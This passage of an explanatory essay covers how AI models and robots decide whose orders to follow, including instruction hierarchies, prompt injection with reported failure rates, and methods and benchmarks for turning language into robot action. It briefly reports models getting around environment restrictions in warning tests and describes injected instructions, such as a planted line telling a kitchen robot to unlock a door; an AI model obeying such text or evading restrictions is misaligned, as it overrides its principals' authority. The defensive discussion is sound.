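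*Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), an Ohio State University press release about the proposal, gives a more modest reason for it. Robots would have limited ability to understand people, so designers would build them to respond to suitable orders from a few people. Better language models have weakened that reason, but the argument from roles has become stronger because a robot that can follow almost any order can do much more for the wrong person.

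One advantage of "any human" is that the robot only has to recognize a human. To apply the alternative law it must also recognize roles, and Murphy and Woods admitted that this would take a lot of research. A robot can compare a voice or a face with stored examples, look for a uniform or a badge, or ask for a password. Each method produces the same two errors as addressee detection. The robot will sometimes accept an impostor and sometimes reject its owner, for example when a cold has changed the owner's voice.

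A role also doesn't entitle someone to give every kind of order. A dinner guest may reasonably ask a robot for a glass of water but not for the code to the burglar alarm. So the designer has to specify which orders each role may give, as Briggs and Scheutz did with rules for supervisors and administrators.

Murphy and Woods's alternative law allows a robot to stop when a stranger shouts "Stop, there's a child behind you," because being a bystander is a role, and stopping is an appropriate response to a bystander's warning. This looks like the hardest case for the law, since a robot that checks credentials first might hit the child, while one that obeys any human would stop. Allowing the exception means passers-by will be able to halt delivery robots for fun, but that seems worth accepting.

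### How AI developers rank instructions

A software agent often can't see or hear who is giving it orders. It receives text from several sources at once, and some of these may conflict. For example, a travel company's booking assistant gets rules from the company that made the underlying model, instructions from the travel company, requests from the customer, and text from the web pages it opens. The developers of the largest models have had to write down which sources take priority.

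OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (businesses like the travel company) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The Spec calls this ranking a chain of command. UCSF's staff guide, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, lists the levels in the previous version, from December 2025, as root, system, developer and user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found that the hierarchy was fundamentally the same after the revision and that the Spec was still the only source of root-level instructions.

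OpenAI gives a level to each of its own rules as well as to each speaker. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard safety rule outranks the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request outranks a default against abuse, which sits below the user's level. Developers and users can't override anything at root or system level. In October, OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, which lets users explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, though he reports that it may make little practical difference.

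An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required the model to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into certain categories. This is close to the Second Law with a longer list of exceptions. The main difference is that the Spec specifies whom to obey.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word *principals* for those whose instructions Claude should act on. These are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and users. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of the company's constitution for Claude, gives Anthropic the highest authority and ties this to its official decision-making processes, so an employee acting alone wouldn't have it. Operators get roughly the trust due to a manager, and they can extend the same trust to their users. Other AI agents, documents, search results and the output of tools are not principals.

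The two companies want their models to use these rankings differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on judgment, and the company hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself. Mowshowitz says OpenAI uses rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. A fixed ranking is easier for outsiders to check, but judgment should work better in conflicts nobody foresaw, such as when a user makes a harmless request that the operator's instructions don't cover.

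### Why a sign or a file is not an order

Neither company gives any authority to text the model comes across. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the rule from the first version of the Spec that the model must treat any instructions in quoted text, images and other media, file attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions". A later version, summarized in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, ranked untrusted text last, below even the weakest default.

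An order gets its authority from the person who gives it. If a robot obeyed whatever it read, anyone who put up a web page or taped a note to a refrigerator would have the owner's authority, and ranking people by authority would be pointless. Asking someone to read a document also isn't asking them to do what it says. For example, a secretary asked to read out a letter demanding payment hasn't been told to pay.

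People can lend their authority to a text. If the owner tells the kitchen robot to follow the recipe on a card, the robot should preheat the oven because that step is on the card. The authority is still the owner's and covers only cooking the dish, so if somebody has added a line about unlocking the back door, the robot should leave the door alone and tell the owner about the line.

Information can still be a good reason to act. A robot that sees a "wet floor" sign should slow down, because the sign is evidence that the floor is wet. A "staff only" sign is evidence of what the building's owner allows. A robot would be wrong to dismiss these signs just because a sign isn't one of its principals.

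This rule is harder for a robot to follow than for a chatbot. Software can label each message to a chatbot with its source before the model reads it, so the model at least receives the customer's request and the web page under different labels. A robot's microphone picks up the owner's voice, a guest's voice and a radio advertisement as unlabeled sound, so the robot has to work out the source of each from the same kinds of cues it uses to tell whether a remark was meant for it.

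### How well models keep to the ranking

A model can still disregard the labels because it processes all the text together and has to learn from training which parts to act on. This failure is generally called *prompt injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, and an indirect attack as one that puts the instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool, such as an email or a web page.

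Training helps models handle ordinary conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* reports scores for GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model, before and after extra training on conflicting instructions. When the developer and the user disagreed, its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 out of 1. Its score rose by almost as much for conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 for those between system and developer instructions. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an earlier OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

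In OpenAI's own tests, newer models almost never fail on direct attacks but still fail on some indirect ones. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI published results for its GPT-6 models in October. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, 鲍 writes that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in the instruction-ranking test and 97.13% in the indirect test. It therefore failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks, a lower rate than its predecessor's. The smaller GPT-6 Luna failed on 4.2%, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the two sets of tests may not have been equally hard, so this may not be a step backward.

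A failure rate of 2.87% is low for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. TechRepublic points out that the rates come from attacks in OpenAI's test environments. They aren't the probability of a break-in at a real company, partly because most web pages contain no attack.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss text they should have taken into account. 鲍 reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect warnings, GPT-6 Sol still got around restrictions in its environment in 28% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, down from 34% for the earlier model. OpenAI noted that the models sometimes mistook obstacles in these tests for prompt injection, which is the software version of the "wet floor" mistake. This makes the results harder to interpret, because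 a model that ignores a warning may have disregarded it despite recognizing it as genuine, or may have mistaken it for prompt injection.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so it makes sense to do some of the checking outside the model. alokrm's guide *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a customer's support ticket. If the ticket contains a request to send an email and the model tries to send one, the surrounding software should block the attempt, because the job was only to summarize one ticket for one employee. The software sets those limits before the model reads the ticket.

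Robots have had a physical version of this since the 1960s. In *guarded motion*, a person drives the robot, and onboard software blocks moves that would cause a collision or break a speed limit unless the person explicitly orders them. Similarly, a home with a robot could have a front door lock that opens only when a resident approves, whatever the robot has heard or read.

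## Turning words into robot actions

Once a robot has determined that an order is meant for it and that it should obey the speaker, it has to turn the words into movements. Engineers have several ways of doing this, which are easiest to compare on a single order. Suppose a person in the kitchen tells the robot, "I've spilled my coffee on the counter. Can you clean it up?" There is a sponge by the sink and a vacuum cleaner in a hall closet, but the person hasn't mentioned either.

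| Method | What the words become | What the developers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A formal goal | The conditions and effects of every action |
| Scoring skills | A choice from a list | A working skill for each item on the list, and an estimate of its chance of success |
| Writing a program | Code that calls the robot's functions | The functions, and examples of their use |
| A VLA | Movements | A large collection of recorded demonstrations |
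| A reasoning model in charge | Smaller orders or calls to skills, revised along the way | A capable VLM, and something that can carry out each step |

Many robots combine two or more of these.

### Translating the order into a goal

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, took typed orders about colored blocks and moved them with a simulated arm. When Winograd told it to pick up a big red block that had a green one on top, it first moved the green block out of the way. When he told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one he meant. It could do this because Winograd had coded its whole world by hand, with a procedure for every word in its vocabulary and an exact record of where every block was.

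Today a language model can translate the order into a formal goal, and a separate program called a planner can search for steps that achieve it. For the spilled coffee, the goal might be that the counter is not wet and the sponge is back in the sink:

$$\neg\,\text{wet}(\text{counter}) \;\land\; \text{in}(\text{sponge}, \text{sink})$$

The planner has a description of each action the robot can take. Wiping the counter requires the robot to be at the counter with the sponge in its hand, and leaves the counter dry. Picking up the sponge requires the robot to be at the sink with an empty hand. The planner works backward from the goal through these requirements to find a full sequence: go to the sink, pick up the sponge, go to the counter, wipe, go back and put the sponge down.

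If the descriptions are accurate, the plan is certain to reach the goal, and a person can read the goal before the robot moves. But the goal may not be what the speaker wanted. If the goal is a dry counter, for example, the robot could reach it by pushing the coffee onto the floor. Kenny's logic of orders had the same weakness, since it counted posting everything on the desk as a satisfactory way to post a letter. A developer can add that the floor and the mail on the counter must also stay dry, but nobody can list everything a person would mind.

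A planner also needs to know where things are, and a robot's cameras leave it unsure. From about 2010, researchers dealt with this by having the robot pick the most probable interpretation of an order. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, describe an early system that split directions into clauses about space and inferred the most probable path from them. The same approach works for objects. The robot estimates how well each phrase in the order fits each object it can see, and multiplies the results:

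$$\text{score}(x) = \prod_{i} p(\text{phrase}_i \text{ fits } x)$$

Suppose the person adds, "Use the cloth by the sink." A dish towel on the oven door might score 0.9 for "the cloth" but only 0.2 for "by the sink", which multiply to 0.18. A sponge cloth next to the faucet might score 0.6 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.54. The robot takes the sponge cloth, though it looks less like a cloth. This works only if the order contains phrases to match, and "Can you clean it up?" contains none that fits a sponge. Liu and colleagues point out that systems of this period handled a narrow range of expressions and couldn't follow abstract orders that left a lot implicit.

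### Scoring the skills a robot already has

Large language models made it possible to infer that a spill calls for a sponge even when the order doesn't mention one, because they were trained on a lot of text about how people clean up. But they had no information about what a particular robot could do. When Google researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt about a spilled drink in 2022, it suggested trying a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the robot could use one.

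Their solution was SayCan. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". A language model estimates how likely each description is as the next step in answering the order. A second component, which has learned from the robot's own attempts, looks at the camera image and estimates the chance that each skill would succeed right now. A skill's score is the product of the two:

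$$\text{score} = \text{relevance to the order} \times \text{chance of success now}$$

With made-up numbers for the spilled coffee, this gives

$$\text{sponge: } 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.24 \qquad \text{vacuum cleaner: } 0.45 \times 0.10 = 0.045$$

The language model scores the vacuum cleaner higher, but it is behind a closet door that the robot can't open reliably. The sponge's combined score is therefore more than five times as high, and it would stay ahead unless the robot's chance of fetching the vacuum cleaner rose above about 53%. The robot finds the sponge, adds that step to the text the language model is continuing, and scores the whole list again. It repeats this until "done" gets the highest score. Of 101 test orders in Google's mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong skills rather than from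 carrying them out.

An advantage of SayCan is that every step comes from a list the developers have tested, and the two numbers show why the robot chose it. A disadvantage is that some skill always has the highest score, even when none is suitable. Suppose the sponge has fallen behind the faucet, so the robot's chance of getting it drops to 0.10 and its score to 0.03. Bringing a can of soda has a relevance of only 0.05, but the robot succeeds at it 90% of the time, so it scores 0.045. This ties with the vacuum cleaner, and if the robot were slightly better at gripping the can, it would respond to the spill by bringing soda. A minimum score would prevent this, and a later method called KnowNo makes the robot ask for help when it is unsure which option is right.

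The language model in the original SayCan also received no images of the kitchen, and it treated every skill it chose as completed. If the robot dropped the sponge on the way to the counter, the model's prompt still listed picking it up as a completed step.

### Writing a program

A list of skills is awkward for an order like "wipe it until it's dry", which requires repeating a step an unknown number of times. Code as Policies, another Google method from 2022, has the language model write a short program instead. The developers give the model some functions for finding and moving things, along with a few examples of orders and the programs that carry them out. For the spilled coffee, it might write this:

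```
sponge = find("sponge")
pick_up(sponge)
for attempt in range(5):
    spill = find("coffee on the counter")
    if spill is None:
        break
    wipe(spill, force=5)
put_down(sponge, "sink")
```

The robot checks the countertop for coffee and wipes, repeating this until it finds none or has wiped five times. Without the limit, it could keep wiping indefinitely if it mistook a permanent brown stain for coffee.

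Code works well for conditions, repetition and arithmetic. Vague words also have to become numbers, so "a bit to the left" might become four centimeters. For "firmly", the word that led Asimov's robot to bend the bar, the model has to choose a force, and it has no better access to the speaker's intention than that robot had. But the number is written in the code, where somebody can check it, and the developers can limit it inside the `wipe` function.

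The program can do only what its functions allow. If `find` returns a yellow cup instead of the sponge, the rest of the program will run on the cup without reporting an error. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, it can try to write that function using existing ones, but it can't create a wiping function from just `find` and `pick_up`.

### Going straight from words to movement

Somebody first has to write the wiping function, which is hard to do by hand because a sponge squashes and coffee spreads. A vision-language-action model (VLA) avoids this problem by learning the movements from examples. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google already had a vision-language model (VLM) that produced orders in English, such as moving a blue block to the left, for a smaller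 model to carry out. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the VLM to control the robot directly.

RT-2 received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out the order. It output a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number indicated whether the task was over, the next three set the position of the gripper, the next three set its angle, and the last set how far to open it. The robot moved its arm a few inches, took a new picture and sent it to the model with the same question. A single order could take dozens of these rounds.

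To teach the model what the numbers did, people operated 13 robots by remote control for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 tasks in three test kitchens. The robots could then do some things that nobody had demonstrated. In an example Lee describes, researchers set out photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot data didn't include her, so the VLM must have learned to link her name to her face during its earlier training on the web.

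A VLA doesn't need a list of skills or functions, but it also gives people nothing to inspect between the order and the movement. If RT-2 had wiped the wrong part of the counter, nobody could have told from its string of numbers whether it had misread the order, failed to see the coffee or done what robots usually did at that counter.

### Orders that say how as well as what

Five roboticists later left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π series of VLAs. The earlier models in the series received a short description of the task and little else. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from April 2026 that receives much more. In the formula for a policy given earlier, they replace the order $\ell$ with a bundle of information:

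$$C_t = (\ell,\ \hat\ell_t,\ g_t,\ m,\ c)$$

Here $\ell$ is still the overall order, such as "clean up the spill", and $\hat\ell_t$ is the current step, such as "pick up the sponge". The goal images $g_t$ show what the robot's cameras should see shortly. The labels $m$ cover speed, quality and mistakes, and $c$ selects one of two ways of controlling the arm. Unlike the overall order, the current step has a time index, so a person or a planner can change it while the robot is working.

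The performance labels come from training. Physical Intelligence had recordings of robots doing the same task well, doing it badly, doing it slowly and failing at it. A model that learns from all of these without knowing which is which learns something like their average. To prevent this, people scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. The length of the recording gave the speed. The model learned to connect low scores with clumsy movements and high scores with good ones. When the robot is working, the developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. A speed of 2,000 means about 2,000 time steps, or 40 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

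Ai and colleagues can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. The model works out how it would adjust a movement with the labels, $v_{\text{with}}$, and without them, $v_{\text{without}}$, and then goes further in the direction of the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

They set $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2.

An experiment on folding laundry supports the explanation about averages. The team trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, but without labels the extra data could make the robot worse at folding.

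These labels give developers more control than they give the person giving the order. Users don't have to say "quality 5" because the software adds it to every order. There is no label for "gently" or "quietly", so someone who wants spilled coffee wiped up quietly has to rely on the wording of the order. A score of 5 reflects what the people who rated the recordings considered good work.

Goal images can convey details that are tedious to put into words. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle. A separate image-generating model uses the current camera views and step to draw what each camera should see a little later. For the spill, it might draw the gripper closed around the sponge. It produces new pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.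 During training, the team randomly left out parts of the bundle so that the robot could also work without pictures or without labels.

### How well π0.7 follows language

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with three to six orders in a row, such as to tidy objects, use furniture or clean up spills. The model followed considerably more of the orders than the company's two previous models. This is encouraging, but the test was small, with at most 84 orders, and the company was comparing the model with its own earlier work.

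Another experiment tested plain and unusual orders separately. All the models did well on plain orders like "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did clearly better than the others when the order described the object indirectly, for example by asking for whatever a person would eat soup with, or for the fruit on the biggest plate. Goal images improved its results further.

In the most informative experiment, researchers gave the robot orders that contradicted its training data. In that data, clearing a table always meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers ordered the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of trash in the tub. A robot that ignored the order and followed its training would get all 12 wrong. They also ordered it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although every recording showed food moving from the fridge to the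 microwave. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both tasks. The goal images were critical on the microwave task. The model that drew them had learned from pictures on the web, so it could depict a plate going into a fridge even though no robot in the data had put one there.

In the paper's experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from the training data, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. One such test was folding a T-shirt with a large industrial robot. Nobody had recorded that robot folding anything, and its size required a different grip from the one in the recordings. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, while ten expert operators who were also new to the task on that robot succeeded in 80.6%.

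These rates matter more when an order takes more steps to carry out. If cleaning up the coffee takes five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the robot will finish the job only 59% of the time unless it can notice a failed step and try again.

### Coaching a robot through a new task

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model of the same name, describes a test in which researchers told a robot to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps one at a time. After several sessions, the team used the person's instructions to train a planner, which could then supply the steps without help. Nobody had to move the robot's arms by remote control to teach it this task.

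BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher named Shi, who said an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, it succeeded 95% of the time. Shi blamed the people for the early failures. That is a fair diagnosis, but a person at home won't spend half an hour rewording a request. If a small change in phrasing has that much effect, the model has learned to follow certain descriptions better than it has learned what people mean by them.

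It is also unclear how new the task was. The company searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection, and considered them quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that in one of the public recordings a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new, and argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces anyway. That definition is reasonable, but the air fryer test is weak evidence that the robot will manage when someone buys an appliance that no robot has ever recorded.

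Developers generally still have to adapt these models to their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announces a service that lets a company upload its own recordings, train a version of the model on them and run it over the internet.

### Putting a reasoning model in charge

A developer can let a general reasoning model direct the vision-language-action model (VLA) instead of training a planner for each task. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 system, the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 chooses the steps and Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA, carries them out. Hansen and Xu explain that developers present the VLA to ER 2 as a tool, alongside others such as navigation software and Google Search.

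For the spilled coffee, ER 2 might send the VLA "pick up the sponge" and monitor the video while the arm moves. If the sponge falls, ER 2 can send the same order again. The original SayCan had no way to decide to do this. ER 2 can also work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause between steps. Parada reports that the system can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The reasoning model can also refuse an unsafe step, and the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures this ability.

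Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a real VLA, with a simulated one and with a human operator moving the robot by remote control. ER 2 did better than the previous version in all three conditions. Including a human operator helps to locate faults, because a task that fails even when a skilled person carries out each step probably had the wrong steps, while the movements are probably to blame if it fails only with the VLA.

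The weak point of this arrangement is the short text that passes between the two models. If the person adds, "Careful, that mug's still hot," but ER 2 sends the VLA only "move the mug", the VLA gets no information about the heat unless it shows in the picture. Hare's reply to Ross's paradox has the same problem.

The VLA also limits what the reasoning model can achieve. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that DeepMind's own figures show that the robots are slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Boston Dynamics has connected its four-legged robot Spot to Gemini Robotics models, and the company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* calls the result an experimental step and "not a hardened application".

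### Fetching medicine from memory

A reasoning model can also control a robot without a VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly to a small library of skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The skills were walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. The library resembles SayCan's list, but Astra has visual input, keeps a memory of the room and gets feedback on how each skill turned out.

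The team first put the robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and told it, "You are a kitchen robot, please explore the space!" Astra chose where the robot should go and look. The robot recorded video, depth images and laser scans along the way, and Astra used them to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator. The copy gave Astra a map of things that would later be out of sight.

Then a person told the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and also asked it to throw out the bad carton. The person didn't say where the medicine was, and the robot couldn't see it.

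1. Astra used images stored during the exploration to work out which drawer to go to.
2. The walking skill took the robot there along a route planned on the map.
3. The drawer skill lined up the right hand with the handle, hooked it and walked the robot backward until the drawer was open.
4. The robot reached in, lifted out the medicine and handed it to the person.
5. It then threw away the carton with its left hand.

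After each skill ran, Astra received the result and new images, and could change its next decision if something had gone wrong. The skills also made small corrections themselves, such as trying again after missing a handle.

HomeBody needed no training data from that kitchen, which is its main advantage over a VLA that a developer has to adapt. Its main weakness is its short list of skills. It could fetch the sponge and set it down in the spilled coffee, but it couldn't wipe, because nobody had given it a skill for wiping. Memory of a room also can't resolve every ambiguity in a request. If the drawer held two people's pills, the map wouldn't help Astra decide which were "my medicine".

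In the team's other demonstration, the robot cleaned up by gathering coffee bags and throwing away spoiled cartons. The two demonstrations show that a general-purpose model with no training for a particular kitchen can get from a vague request to an object it can't see, but not that it usually does. One success can't rule out a success rate as low as 5% with the usual 95% confidence, because a robot with that rate would still succeed on one attempt in 20. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out any rate below about 74%. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, notes that the tasks took a long time and that the team had sped up the videos considerably.

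A repeated test on unfamiliar scenes would be better evidence of reliability. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one from November that uses a simulated version of the same robot. Each language model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so a model that had only memorized one kitchen would do badly.

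### Knowing when the order is fulfilled

Whatever method a robot uses to turn words into movements, it needs a way to detect when to stop. A planner treats the counter as dry once wiping has finished, because its description of wiping includes that effect. The program checks the counter for coffee. A robot that directs a VLA has to judge from video, which is difficult because a half-wiped counter and a clean one can look alike.

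In one test by Hansen and Xu, ER 2 watched a task and placed each video frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, which was better than the competing models they tested and well above the 20% expected from random guessing. The score counts all errors equally, whether ER 2 mistakes a finished job for one that is 70% done or for one that has barely started. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that ER 2 can tell when a job is finished, because the top band includes both a clean counter and one that needs another wipe.

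In the other test, ER 2 had to find the exact frame in which something happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An error of about a second is harmless when wiping a counter, but its effect when pouring depends on the flow rate. At 50 milliliters a second, a robot that stops 0.96 seconds late pours an extra 48 milliliters, which may well be enough to cause a spill.

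## Testing whether the words made a difference

A robot told to pour coffee may do it correctly without using the order. If the counter holds only a coffee pot and an empty cup, pouring is the obvious thing to do, and a robot can learn in training to pour whenever it sees the two together. Its success rate would look excellent, but it would also pour if someone asked it to put the cup away.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how well a robot can do without its orders. They trained a VLA on camera images with the orders hidden, then ran it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the orders. A robot hardly needed words to do these tasks, so a good score on them can't show that it understood any. The model that had the orders may still have been using them, though.

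They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that researchers most often use for VLAs, which has four suites of ten tasks each. On the Object suite, the model without words did slightly better than the normal one, with 99.6% against 98.8%. On the Spatial and Long suites, it was six to eight points behind. On the Goal suite, it scored 9.8%, against 97.4% for the normal model. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the camera image doesn't show which one the person wants, and picking one at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

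Lian and colleagues express the problem as an inequality:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Here $v$ is what the robot sees, $\ell$ is the order and $a$ is the action. The right side is how uncertain you still are about the order after seeing the scene, and the left side is how much knowing the action reduces that uncertainty. If each scene in the training data comes with only one order, the right side is zero, so the left side must be too. A model can then copy every demonstration perfectly without learning what the words mean.

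This shortcut stops working when the surroundings change. Lian and colleagues also trained a model without words on two large collections of real robot recordings, and it fitted them almost as well as a normal model did. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, its success rate was close to zero, while the normal model's averaged 55.2%.

### Six changes to try

The criterion for obedience requires a tester to change the order while keeping the scene the same. A tester can also keep the same order, such as "Put the cup on the top shelf", and change the scene.

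| Change | What a robot that understood would do | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the order | Wait, or ask what to do | If it shelves the cup anyway, the scene alone was enough |
| Replace the order with nonsense, such as "xxx" | Wait, or ask | If it shelves the cup, it acts whether or not the words mean anything |
| Paraphrase the order: "Could the mug go on the highest shelf?" | Shelve the cup as before | If it fails, it has learned particular phrases |
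| Swap the positions of the cup and a bowl | Reach for the cup in its new place | If it reaches for the old place, it has learned a position |
| Name something absent: "Put the teapot on the top shelf" | Stop, and perhaps say there is no teapot | If it shelves the cup, the noun had little effect |
| After a failure, reverse a useful correction, so that "reach higher" becomes "reach lower" | Do better with the real correction | If both work equally well, their content made no difference |

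The first of these changes is harder to interpret than it looks. A robot that fails without an order may only be reacting to a blank input that it never met in training. It is more informative to give it a valid order for a different task in the same scene, and count how often it does the original task anyway. If $S_{\text{right}}$ is its success at the original task with the right order and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ its success at that same task with the wrong one, the share of its success that depends on the order is

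$$\frac{S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{right}}}$$

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports this test on a modified version of $\pi_{0.5}$. The robot's success rate fell from 75.59% to 2.88%, a relative drop of about 96%. This shows that the words controlled what the robot did, but not that it carried out the new order correctly.

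Results also vary by chance. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran one model twice from the same 500 starting positions, and the two runs disagreed on 4% of attempts. They calculated that a test of this size couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than 2.6 points.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the orders given to OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, and the model's success on the Object suite hardly changed. They then gave models orders for a different object in the same scene, for example replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero because the robots tended to keep fetching the original object.

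Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, typed "xxx" in place of an order to put salad dressing in a basket, and the robot still went for the salad dressing. When they restored the order but took the bottle away, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. These are individual runs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

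Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when an object moves. Success dropped to zero for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and for $\pi_{0.5}$ the limit was about 0.4. These failures may have nothing to do with language, because the robot might identify the right object and still be bad at reaching for it somewhere new.

### Why some robots seem indifferent to wording and others fragile

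Fei and colleagues also reworded orders without changing their meaning. Success fell by an average of 25.3 points across ten models, less than it fell after most of their other changes, such as moving the camera. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found rewording much more harmful. It used 4,092 paraphrases of 43 types, and success fell by 22.8 to 51.9 points in the seven model configurations tested. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points, twice its loss in the earlier test.

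The two results differ mainly because Kim and colleagues used only the Goal suite, where the order is the robot's only clue to the task. Rewording an order can't lower a robot's success rate if the robot ignores the order. Li and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the effects of wrong orders and of paraphrases on three models in all four suites. Paraphrases lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ only on the Goal suite, where both models succeeded only when given the right order. The original OpenVLA depended on the order in every suite, and a single paraphrase cut its success rate on the Spatial suite from 85.6% to 47.6%.

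One of Fei and colleagues' findings is hard to reconcile with this. They reported that removing the order significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on the Long suite, although the model could not have determined from any camera image which of the Goal suite's ten tasks to do.

Behaving the same way when an order is reworded is a good sign only if the robot also changes its behavior when the order's meaning changes. Otherwise, a tester could mistake a robot that ignores language for one that understands it very well.

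The results also depend on the choice of paraphrases. Kim and colleagues found that renaming an object, such as calling the stove a cooktop, hurt performance the most. Li and colleagues had a language model write their paraphrases and told it to keep every reference to an object, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10.4 points on the same suite. Some of Kim and colleagues' paraphrases were also very indirect, such as "The stove is still off." A person would usually understand that hint, but missing it is more forgivable than failing to recognize the word "cooktop".

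A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. A member of Li's team read 240 of their paraphrases and judged that 78 changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Without those 78, each estimate stayed within its original margin of error.

Li and colleagues largely removed OpenVLA's sensitivity to simple rewording with about an hour of further training. They used the same demonstrations but replaced the original orders with paraphrases. Afterward, success was 2 points higher with a new paraphrase than with the original wording. A copy that had the same extra training with the original orders still lost 32 points when given a new paraphrase. The retrained robot depended on its orders as much as before, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring them.

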